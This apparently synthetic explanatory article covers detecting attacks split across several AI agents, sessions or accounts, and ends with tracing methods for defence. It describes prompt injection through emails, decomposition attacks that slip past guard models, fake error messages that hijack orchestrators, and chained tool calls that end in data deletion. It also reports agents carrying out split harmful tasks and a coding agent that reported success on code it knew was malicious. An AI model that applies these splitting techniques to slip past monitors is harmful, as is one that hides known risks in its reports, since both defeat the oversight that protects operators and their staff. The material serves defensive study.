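# Detecting attacks that span several AI agents

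## Agents, handoffs and the ways an attack can be split

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a task, picks an action such as searching a mailbox or running a command, reads the result and picks the next action, until it has finished the job. Companies increasingly put several agents on one job, with one agent dividing the work among the others.

An attacker can divide work too. A theft of company data might consist of a database lookup, a summary and an email, each of which would look like ordinary office business to a security check that examined it alone. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *compositional attack* for a harmful effect that someone has spread over operations that can each be legitimate. To detect one, a defender has to collect the pieces and work out that they belong together before judging the whole. How hard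 this is depends a great deal on how the attacker split the work, because the split determines who can see all the pieces.

### Agents, tools and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it outputs a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For example, a call to a mail tool would include a recipient, a subject and a body. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's *context*, the text the model reads before producing its next output.

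That software is the *harness*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also calls it a "scaffold". The harness assembles the context, dispatches tool calls, shows the user approval prompts and manages *sessions*. A session is one continuous run with its own context, which the next session does not inherit by default.

Defenders care about the harness because every action the model originates passes through it before reaching a file or a server. A check there can inspect the proposed call and, in many harnesses, stop it. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, a call can set off further processes, or effects on a remote service, that the harness never observes.

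Attacks also enter through the context. A user's instructions and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text, and the model may treat the page's contents as instructions from the user. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse". An outsider who can place text where an agent will read it can therefore try to give the agent orders, a technique called *indirect prompt injection*.

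### What a handoff passes on

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which an *orchestrator* agent reads the user's request and writes a brief for each of several *sub-agents*. Another agent, the *merger*, combines their proposals into a final action, such as a payment schedule or a grant of access. This arrangement is attractive because each agent works from a shorter context and a company can specialise, audit or replace the agents separately.

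In a *handoff*, one agent passes a task to another, along with some of its context and authority. How much context it passes depends on the software, and two large vendors have chosen opposite defaults. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a sub-agent normally starts without the parent agent's conversation or the results of the parent's tool calls. It gets its own system prompt (its standing instructions), its tool definitions, the project's instruction file and the parent's brief. Only its final message returns to the parent. A sub-agent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far is called a *fork*, and is the exception to this default.

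In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, by contrast, the new agent takes over the conversation and sees all the earlier history unless the developer adds a filter. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes an alternative in which a manager agent calls the specialists as tools and stays responsible for the final answer.

Each default creates a security risk. A sub-agent that starts fresh with the brief "fetch the staff addresses" cannot check why anyone wants them, because the reason is in a context it cannot read. An agent that inherits the full history can look up the reason, but it also inherits any instruction planted in that history.

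Handoffs lose information even when nobody is attacking. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build agents, includes a case in which an orchestrator asked a sub-agent for a program to review contracts but left one field name out of the brief. The sub-agent guessed at other names, and the finished program never received the contract under review. Some losses are harder to spot because the handoff note still mentions the requirement. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that a document lacks the security approval it needs before it can go to an outside party. The handoff note describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document. In the paper's simulated chains of handoffs, repeated compression weakened or dropped such a requirement in 97.2% of runs, and the last agent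 chose the forbidden action in 31.9%.

Even careful notes omit observations whose importance the writer did not grasp. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traces much of the damage to notes written from earlier notes, because later agents never see the omitted observations and cannot compare them with their own. An odd email detail that looks harmless on its own could easily be lost this way.

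Chen and colleagues distinguish such *loss* from *tampering*, where someone changes a requirement on purpose. Both can lead to a final action that breaks a limit the user set, so a defender who finds a broken limit at the end of a chain of agents doesn't yet know whether there was an attacker.

Two open standards carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools, data sources and other services. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects independent agents so that they can delegate tasks to each other across vendors and organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

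### An email, three agents and a mailing to the staff

In *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), who built a detector called AScope, give the example of a company that runs three agents. A planning agent reads incoming mail and organises work, a data agent can query the staff database, and a third agent can send messages through the company's Gmail.

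An email arrives from outside with an instruction planted in its text. The planning agent treats the instruction as part of its job and asks the data agent for employees' email addresses. The data agent returns them, and the planning agent has the third agent send messages to those addresses. The company's staff then receive phishing mail (messages meant to trick them into, for instance, giving up a password) from one of the company's own systems.

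The data agent's job is to look up colleagues' addresses, and the third agent's job is to send internal mail. Neither needs to read the original email to do this, and if the planning agent's briefs are short, neither has any reason to suspect an attack. The planning agent did read the email, but the attacker has already steered it. The attack is visible only when someone traces the path from the outside email through the database to the outgoing messages.

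### Who is attacking

The attacker in that example is an outsider who controls some content the agents will read. Besides emails, Zhang and colleagues list documents, tool descriptions, software package instructions and messages from other agents as possible carriers. This attacker cannot alter the harness or its settings and can use only the permissions the agents already have. The user is a bystander or a victim. Nobody at the company asked for a mailing to the staff, so a defender who compared the agents' actions with the authorised task would find a mismatch.

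That comparison is much less useful against the second attacker, the user. In a *decomposition attack*, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. Every request is authentic, and the agents do exactly what the user asked. The defender has to rely on the operator's rules or work out what the combined answers make possible. All this assumes that the operator and the user are different parties, such as an employer and its staff or a model provider and its customers. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer is both the operator and the user.

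*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict version of the definition, with three conditions. The service refuses the harmful task when asked directly. The attacker's own, weaker model cannot complete the task without the service. That weaker model can split the task into several requests, and a check that sees only one request at a time ought to allow each of them. The last condition excludes attacks that a better filter on single requests would catch, which leaves the harder cases.

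### Four places to cut

The simplest way to split an attack is across the steps of one session. Zhang and colleagues describe a maintenance task in which an agent reads a value from a local file and copies it into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public address book. Both steps are routine, but the value is a server's password-like credential, and whoever controls the domain can now read it. A single harness handles both calls, so it could in principle capture the whole attack, apart from effects beyond its reach. A check will still miss the attack if it no longer has a record of the first call when it examines the second.

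In the staff-mailing example, the attack is split between agents connected by handoffs. No single agent necessarily sees the whole attack, and under Anthropic's default even the parent agent receives only each sub-agent's final report. The operator who runs all three agents could reconstruct the attack if it records what each agent did and can match up the records. If A2A connects agents that belong to different companies, each company holds the records of its own part, and the companies have to cooperate to see the whole attack.

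An attacker can also split an attack across sessions. Because an agent's context usually resets between sessions, the pieces have to accumulate somewhere else. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) names several such places: an agent's long-term memory, a shared notepad, a database row, a file and a queue of scheduled jobs. In one of its examples, the first session lists files, the second reads a configuration file, the third summarises the credentials in it and the fourth sends a "report" to an outside address. The pieces can also accumulate in the attacker's own notes, as when someone asks hundreds of harmless questions and works out a company's internal structure from the answers. The staff mailing would be a cross-session attack if the data agent saved the addresses to a shared file on Monday and a fresh session picked them up on Thursday.

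In these cases, the operator or the model provider could see the whole attack if it keeps the records and can link them by a stable identifier, such as an account. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models that unfold over several turns, treats such linkage as a requirement for reliable detection. Linking calls has become harder for an outside tool server. The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 removes sessions, so each call stands alone and any copy of the server can answer it, according to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A developer can still pass an identifier from call to call, but the protocol no longer supplies a session identifier.

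The last way to split an attack is across accounts, or across agents with no visible connection, and the attacker may then be the only one who can see the whole attack. Sun, Zhao and colleagues distinguish a *linkable group*, the set of requests that the service can tell belong together, for instance because they came from one account, from an *access coalition*, the set of requests whose answers end up with one party. The two may not match. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different component of something harmful. The provider may have the full text of all three requests and still not know whether one person is assembling the answers or three strangers each wanted one component for their own reasons, because the assembling happens elsewhere.

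Providers sometimes link separate accounts to one attacker. OpenAI (2025) banned a set of ChatGPT accounts used to try to develop malicious software, and judged that the activity was connected to one Russian-language operator managing several accounts. Part of its evidence about who was behind them came from posts in a Telegram channel, outside the provider's own traffic. Switching accounts also has drawbacks for the attacker. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) mentions the repeated sign-ups, the need for different payment or verification methods, and the chance that the switching itself looks abnormal.

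If the attacker spreads the requests over several companies' models, no single provider has all of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced plans to share what they know about Chinese-linked attempts to copy their models, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. That plan covers one narrow kind of abuse, and matching up suspicious fragments of other attacks would require much broader sharing.

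### How to score a detector

Researchers compare detectors by running them on traces, the recorded messages, tool calls and results of one or more agents, after labelling each trace as an attack or as harmless. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 traces, of which 50 are attacks, and a detector produces these (invented) results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack | 40 | 10 | 50 |
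| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |

*Recall* is the share of real attacks that the detector flags (40 of 50, or 80%). *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real attacks (40 of 78, or about 51%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless traces that set off an alarm (38 of 950, or 4%).

*F1* combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.625 here. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, but on this test set its precision would be 5% and its F1 under 0.1.

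Many detectors output a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. *AUC*, the area under the curve, summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under a plot of recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless trace, with ties counting half, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still have poor recall at the very low false-positive rates that a busy service needs.

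Precision depends on how common attacks are, and attacks usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. If the detector in the table were run on 100,000 traces containing the same 50 attacks, with recall and the false-positive rate unchanged, it would raise 40 true alarms and 3,998 false ones, and precision would drop to about 1%.

The false-positive rate depends on which harmless traces the testers picked. Azarafrooz reports false alarms on easy harmless traffic separately from those on harmless traffic that resembles an attack. Sun, Zhao and colleagues consider a defence usable only if it blocks at most 1% of harmless requests for the components an attacker would need and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

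The meaning of a false-positive rate also depends on what the testers count as one case. If the rate is 1% per step and errors are independent, a harmless job of 100 steps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

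## Why checks on single steps miss split attacks

Most safeguards on agents judge one item at a time, such as a user's message or a proposed tool call. In *ChainWatch*, Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) examined three published defences for MCP. They consider all three effective against attacks that use a single call or a single server, but found that the designers had tested them only against such attacks. A split attack is harder to stop because the item being checked may not contain evidence of the attack, in which case a better classifier doesn't help.

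### The same request in honest work

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal condition for a decomposition attack. Let h be a harmful goal and let q₁, …, qₖ be the user's requests. Then

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i,

where ⊨ means "is enough to achieve". The requests together achieve the harm, and no single request does.

An attack can be easy to detect even if no single step does harm. Making a fake bank login page steals nothing by itself, but few people have an honest reason to request one, so a filter could block such requests while refusing few honest users. To stay hidden, the attacker also has to choose requests that honest people make.

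Suppose one step of a split attack is a request for the staff's email addresses. A checker that reads only this request receives the same words whether they come from the attacker or from someone organising the office party, so it has to treat the two alike.

The same point can take the form of a limit on error rates. Let A be the distribution of single requests in attacks and H their distribution in honest work. At any given threshold, the checker flags some set F of requests. Its recall on single requests is A(F), the probability that an attacker's request falls in that set, and its false-positive rate is H(F). Therefore

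recall − false-positive rate = A(F) − H(F) ≤ the largest value of |A(S) − H(S)| over all sets S of requests.

The right-hand side depends on how closely the attacker's requests resemble honest ones, and improving the checker doesn't change it. It is zero if the attacker makes the same requests in the same proportions as honest users. Recall then equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing.

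The operator could block all requests for staff addresses, but if one in 10,000 were part of an attack (an invented figure), this would block 9,999 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

This limit depends on what the checker reads. A monitor that also receives the earlier requests gets different input for an attack than for honest use, which is why some monitors reread the conversation as it grows. Real attackers also imitate honest traffic imperfectly, so a checker that reads single requests can usually still detect some attacks. Measuring how many requires experiments.

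### Whole tasks and split tasks

In 2024, two groups (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt; Glukhov and colleagues) demonstrated decomposition attacks on language models that only produced text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents that take actions. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with a database, a code-hosting service, cloud storage and chat. Nearly half the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

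The researchers began with 101 hand-written templates. Each template is a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges show which steps need the output of others, so no single step completes the attack. Software filled the nodes with actions from a catalogue of 335, each neutral on its own, and a language model turned each graph into a description of the harmful goal.

Neutral actions can become harmful once they have concrete values. Inserting a row into a database is routine, but a safety filter will readily refuse an instruction to insert a backdated row into an audit log. So in a further step, GPT-4o, which received only the harmful task and a description of the workplace, rewrote each task as a series of subtasks that put the operation and the incriminating values in separate instructions. Often one subtask wrote something to a file and a later one referred to that file. This produced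 1,522 subtasks, with a mean of six per task.

Kothamasu and colleagues then gave the subtasks, one at a time, to three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of them benign, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. A person labelled a random sample of 150 subtasks and agreed with the guards on 95% to 99% of them, so the guards weren't simply missing obvious harm.

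An attack has about six subtasks, so at a 3% flag rate, a guard would flag at least one subtask in about one of every six attacks if the flags fell independently. The usefulness of those flags depends on how often the same guard flags honest office requests. If it also flags 3% of those, its alarms don't help identify who is attacking.

The guards also read only the instructions, not any files those instructions pointed to. A single-step check that opened the files would have had more information and probably worked better, so the 97% isn't a limit on how well single-step checks can perform.

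In the main experiment, seven agents attempted every task twice, once whole and once split into subtasks. In the split version, the researchers cleared the conversation after each subtask, as if the requests came from different accounts, so the agent's earlier work remained only in the files and databases it had changed. An attack succeeded if it met all of the task's conditions, and refusing any subtask counted as refusing the whole task.

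| Model | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Succeeded, whole | Succeeded, split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

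Six of the seven agents recognised most of the harmful tasks when they saw them whole, so they had the relevant knowledge. They had no opportunity to use it when the tasks were split.

The stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, succeeded less often, but only partly because they refused more. Refusals account for about a third of GPT-5.6-sol's failures on split tasks and about a quarter of Claude Opus 5's. The rest were mistakes in carrying out the work, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking, based on their reading of the transcripts. An operator can't count on an attacker's agent continuing to make such mistakes.

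The researchers also wanted to show that an attacker needs a capable model for these tasks. They gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its safety training removed, and it completed none of them, though it never refused. This is good evidence that the whole tasks require a capable model, but the researchers didn't test the small model on the split versions, and it might have managed some of the easier pieces. An attacker who can do some pieces on their own hardware needs to send the provider fewer requests, which leaves the provider with less to detect.

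### What goes missing at a handoff

In DecompBench the agent at least receives the attacker's own requests. After a handoff, an agent may have only another agent's version of them.

In the staff-mailing example, the brief given to the data agent may leave out what the user asked for, that the idea came from an outside email, and what the planning agent had authority to order. Without those facts, the brief looks the same as an honest one, so the data agent and any check on its query have the same limit as single-request checkers.

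The other problem is that an orchestrator trusts what its sub-agents report. It decides which agent to call next partly from the status reports and error messages they return. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, exploited this in an attack they call *control-flow hijacking*. They planted fake error messages in files and web pages. These messages presented running some code as the remedy. The sub-agent that read the message included it in its report, and the orchestrator trusted the report and told another agent to run the code.

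Security researchers call a program in the sub-agent's position a *confused deputy* because an outsider is using the program's authority. The agent that runs the code receives the instruction from the orchestrator, and nothing shows that an outsider wrote it.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with models from OpenAI and Google. The systems executed code from a malicious web page in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Older prompt-injection texts, which address the agent directly, worked in at most 1% of trials.

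The results for GPT-4o show that the handoff can make an attack succeed even when the model is cautious about direct requests. When the user openly asked it to run this kind of code, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and the attack never succeeded. When the same sort of instruction came from a web page through a sub-agent's report, the code ran in 58% to 90% of trials.

Warnings from one agent also did not stop others from ordering or running malicious code. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent wrote one instead, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it.

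GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are old models, so the success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The runs also don't meet the formal condition for a split attack, because the script that the last agent ran was plainly malicious. Checking it before execution could have stopped the attack without any information about the earlier steps. The experiment does show that one agent's suspicion or refusal doesn't protect the others unless the software passes it on and the other agents act on it.

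Sometimes the orchestrator itself splits the attack. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to sync customer account data to a cloud dashboard so that board members can see live figures on their personal devices. The orchestrator divides this into subtasks that extract, reformat and publish the records. Each subtask is routine, but the plan puts personal data in an outside workspace without the approval that company policy requires. In 14 such scenarios, the safety classifiers passed every request and every subtask.

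Ahad and colleagues offer a proof that no upgrade to a classifier of single subtasks can close this gap. The proof adds little, because they define the attack as a plan that breaks policy as a whole but whose subtasks all pass the classifier. If a better classifier caught one of the subtasks, the plan would no longer count as an attack. Their test of the proposed defence, a language model that compares the whole plan with the policy before any agent starts, has a similar problem. They report that it detected all ten confirmed attacks, but they counted a plan as confirmed only if that same model had flagged it. Another model had judged all 14 plans to be policy violations, and the defence flagged ten of them.

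In this scenario, the user's original sentence already names the customer data, the cloud service and the personal devices. The input filters processed the whole sentence but passed it because they lacked the company's rule about approvals. A checker can receive the entire attack as input and still miss it if it doesn't have the rule the attack breaks.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used the company's Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

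The attackers wrote a framework in which Claude served as the orchestrator and gave Claude sub-agents technical jobs, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, checking whether credentials worked, extracting data, and moving between machines on a network. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the sub-agents lacked the context that would have shown it was part of an attack. The framework tracked the attack's progress and combined results from many sessions.

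Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most serious moves, such as going from reconnaissance to exploitation. In a shorter account of the operation, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

Besides splitting the work, the attackers falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. A request to try someone's credentials on a network is suspicious by itself, so an attacker needs an innocent explanation for it. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, make much the same requests with permission. A checker that reads only one request can't tell whether the requester has permission.

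Anthropic had all of the operation's traffic that went through Claude, and it did eventually notice the attack. It said that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", but didn't name the detector or the signal that set it off. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is far faster than human hackers could work. Pace and volume are therefore plausible signals, but this is an inference.

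Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators mapped the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as they identified them. Logan Graham, head of the company's Frontier Red Team, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that the group had used sophisticated network infrastructure to get around safeguards and detection. The hearing transcript seems to place the detection within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, but the relevant sentence is garbled (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

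All of this comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers misused, and outsiders can't tell from it which checks failed or how much traffic the successful check needed. Still, it is a real example in which individual jobs passed the checks and the attack was detected from the accumulated activity. The response came too late for the organisations whose systems the group had already entered. Anthropic said afterwards that it had improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and was building prototypes of systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

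### When one step gives the attack away

Many split attacks contain a step that a good single-step check could catch. How many do depends partly on how skillfully the task is split. In MT-AgentRisk, another benchmark of harmful tasks spread over several turns, the harm is often visible in the individual pieces. When Kothamasu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, the agent refused 24.4% of MT-AgentRisk's split tasks, compared with 5.7% of DecompBench's.

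Harm can also show in the agent's output, even when the user's requests look innocent. In a decomposition attack that Pramod and colleagues describe, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. The data theft, which was the attacker's ultimate goal, happens at message 68. A check on the draft alone could have stopped the attack more than 50 messages before the theft.

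Other attacks become visible only at the end. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studies *sequential tool attack chaining*, in which a series of harmless tool calls prepares for a harmful last one. In its main example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and finally to clear out all archives, which destroys the only remaining copy.

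Language models built the attacks. One planned a chain of two to six calls, another ran the calls in a test environment and fixed those that failed, and a third wrote user messages that would plausibly lead to the harmless calls. The researchers presented these messages and calls to the target agent as the conversation so far. A fourth model then had up to three turns to persuade the agent to make the last call.

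The attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across 483 cases and eight agents. The judge model rated fewer than 2% of the attacker's messages as harmful, and the agents refused in fewer than 4% of cases. The success rate against GPT-4.1 was 35.5% with live file and browser tools, where the attacker had to discover what was on the system.

A control experiment suggests that splitting the attack explains only part of the 91.2% success rate. On a subset of 390 cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single innocent-sounding request for the final goal, with no chain before it, succeeded 72.8% of the time. The chain added about 22 percentage points. This gain also requires an attacker who can supply a false history, because the agents never carried out the earlier steps themselves.

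A check on the last call could prevent much of the harm if it has the right information. Deleting every archive is an ordinary clean-up on most computers, but here it is dangerous because one archive holds the only copy of a document. The check could detect this from the current state of the files, without rereading the conversation. Li and colleagues recommend asking the user to confirm destructive actions and comparing the system's state before and after a call, but they didn't test either measure.

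Telling an agent to consider the whole conversation gave only limited protection in tests. One such instruction had GPT-4.1 weigh the harms and benefits of each call given everything that came before it. This cut the attack's success rate on the first turn from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn, after the attacker had adapted, the rate was back up to 86.7%. An alternative that gave the agent lessons from earlier attacks held up better, at 78.1%. The agent in these tests was judging its own next action while the attacker talked to it, so a separate monitor that the attacker can't address might do better.

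The staff mailing could also be caught at its last call, because a filter on outgoing mail could recognise the phishing message without knowing where the addresses came from. In the example of the credential copied into a DNS record, software could compare each outgoing value with a list of the company's secrets.

These defences work only if the attack ends with a harmful call that passes through a system the defender controls. An attacker who only collects answers and combines them elsewhere never makes such a call.

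## Recording what several agents do as one trace

A defender needs the steps of a split attack in one record to judge the attack as a whole. In the staff-mailing example, the three agents might write three separate logs. Even if each log were complete, the defender might not be able to tell whether the database lookup at 10:02 was related to the email that arrived at 10:01. To connect these events, the agents' software has to attach identifiers to each one as it happens, because guessing the connections afterwards is slow and error-prone.

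### What to write down for each event

An event is one thing that an agent did or received, such as a tool call, a handoff or an incoming message. For the lookup in the staff mailing, a useful record would hold the following:

| Field | Content for the database lookup |
|---|---|
| Agent | The data agent |
| Session | The run in which the data agent received the job |
| User | The person or scheduled job that the agents were working for |
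| Parent event | The planning agent's handoff |
| Tool | The staff database |
| Arguments | A query for employees' email addresses |
| Result | The addresses |
| Time | When the query started and ended |
| Source of content | The planning agent's brief, written after it read an outside email |

The agent and user fields should come from a login or another verified credential. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), for example, a program connecting to a tool server may state its own name and version, but the protocol doesn't verify them and they shouldn't be relied on for security decisions.

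The source of content is the hardest field to fill in. Software can record which texts were in the model's context when it produced a tool call, but not which of them the model acted on. If the planning agent had read 40 emails before asking for the addresses, all 40 would be possible sources.

### One trace through two handoffs

Engineers solved much of the joining problem years ago for websites, where one click can set off requests to dozens of servers. The usual method is *distributed tracing*, which records each operation as a *span*. Each span contains its own identifier, the identifier of its *parent* (the operation that called it), and a *trace identifier* shared by everything that follows from the same starting event.

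Programs need a common format for passing these identifiers along. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes one, called Trace Context. Its main field, `traceparent`, is a line of text such as this one from the MCP specification:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The sender passes the receiver a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of its current operation and a set of flags. The receiver copies the trace identifier, records the sender's operation as the parent of its own and gives its own operation a new identifier.

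With this method, the staff mailing would produce six spans, all with the same trace identifier:

| Span | Agent | Parent | Action | Source of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Planning | None | Starts processing the inbox | The company's standing task |
| B | Planning | A | Reads the email | An outside sender |
| C | Planning | A | Asks the data agent for addresses | B |
| D | Data | C | Queries the staff database | C |
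| E | Planning | A | Asks the third agent to send messages | B and D |
| F | Third | E | Sends the messages | E |

At the first handoff, the planning agent's software sends the trace identifier and C's identifier along with the brief. The data agent's software reads both identifiers and records its query as D, with C as the parent. The second handoff works the same way, with E in place of C. An investigator who starts from the outgoing messages can follow the parent links from F to E to A, then list everything else that happened under A.

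The parent column alone doesn't show that the email caused the lookup, because B and C are both children of A and look like two jobs from the same morning. A parent identifier records only who called whom, so the defender needs the source column to see where the request came from.

If the data agent drops the identifiers, its query starts a new trace with no parent and looks like any other lookup that day. The planning agent's log may still contain the brief it sent and the answer it got back, so the defender would know that a lookup took place, but not which query ran or which records it touched. The work of any agents that the data agent called would also be missing from the original trace. If the planning agent dropped the identifiers at both handoffs, there would be three unconnected traces, and the two containing the lookup and the mailing would look like ordinary office work.

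Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, recommends in its guide to recording what agents do that the calling agent record the handoff and the called agent record its own work under its own name. That way, the handoff is recorded even if the called agent logs nothing.

### What the standards require

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains widely used tracing software and agreed names for the fields in a trace. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for invoking an agent, with fields for the agent's identifier, the conversation and a data source. The data source field identifies a source that the agent used, but a defender would need more detail to trace one sentence in a brief to an outsider's email. Recording the system instructions and chat history is opt-in, so a default recording would show that the planning agent called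 the data agent but leave out the planted text.

These conventions have the status "Development", so names can still change. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there as of 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Older recording software is supposed to keep using the older names unless someone switches it over. A company with several agent frameworks may therefore have to translate between sets of names before it can search its traces.

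The Model Context Protocol (MCP) reserves a place in each message for `traceparent` and two companion fields. They are optional, but a program that includes them must use the W3C formats. According to the proposal behind this rule, traces would break if one program wrote the identifier under a different name from the one the next program looked for.

In July 2026, Narayan and colleagues wrote that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't require audit logging of tool calls, and that attacks spread over several calls therefore leave no trace at the protocol level. The first claim is still correct under the specification dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lists four things that servers must do, including validating inputs and limiting the rate of calls, and logging isn't one of them. It recommends, but doesn't require, that clients, the programs that call tools on an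 agent's behalf, log tool usage for audit purposes.

The second part now needs qualifying, because a client can send trace identifiers with every call. But an identifier only helps join records that somebody kept, and MCP's logging feature doesn't supply those records. It let a server send diagnostic messages to a client that asked for them, but Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) now marks it as deprecated and directs developers to OpenTelemetry or ordinary error output.

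Support in the official software kits also varies. The Python kit creates a span for every message "out of the box", according to its Model Context Protocol documentation. But Kludex (2026), who added the feature, explained in *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* that nothing is recorded until the user sets up an OpenTelemetry recorder. The Ruby kit passes the identifiers through unchanged and leaves the rest to the developer, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. An operator should therefore check that a test call appears in the log. An MCP working group is drafting a standard way to insert checks into the message flow and plans to include audit logging among its examples, according to the group's Model Context Protocol page.

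A2A, the protocol for delegating work between independent agents, gives each task an identifier and can group related tasks under a context identifier. When agents from two companies work on the same job, these identifiers help the companies match their records of it, but don't give either company the other's record of the tool calls made during the job.

### Where to put the recorder

A recorder inside the agent framework has the most direct access to what the agents were trying to do. It can store the briefs, the model's replies and its tool choices, and attach identifiers at each handoff. Some products have made this easier to set up. For instance, Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). For other frameworks, someone has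 to find the right places in the code and keep up with changes, which takes "substantial engineering time" according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work.

The main weakness of a framework's log is that it stops at the tool call, so it may miss what a script does after the agent starts it.

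A company can also send the traffic of all its agents through a shared *proxy*, a program that passes messages on and keeps a copy. The ChainWatch design of Narayan and colleagues puts a proxy between the MCP client and its servers, where it would receive every tool call and response without changing the model or the servers. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider a proxy in front of agents that belong to different teams and share no messages or memory. It records the prompt and the sequence of tools for each session, and the time, the size of the data and whether the call succeeded for each call.

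This arrangement suits a company whose teams use different frameworks, because one recorder covers them all. But the recorder has no access to an agent's internal state, and it misses anything that doesn't pass through it, such as a command an agent runs on its own machine.

The operating system is the place to catch those commands. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder that works there without changing the agent. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. One program reads the agent's exchanges with the language model in the encryption library, where they are in plain text. Another reports when a process starts, opens a file or connects to the network. A filter keeps only events from the agent and the processes descended from it.

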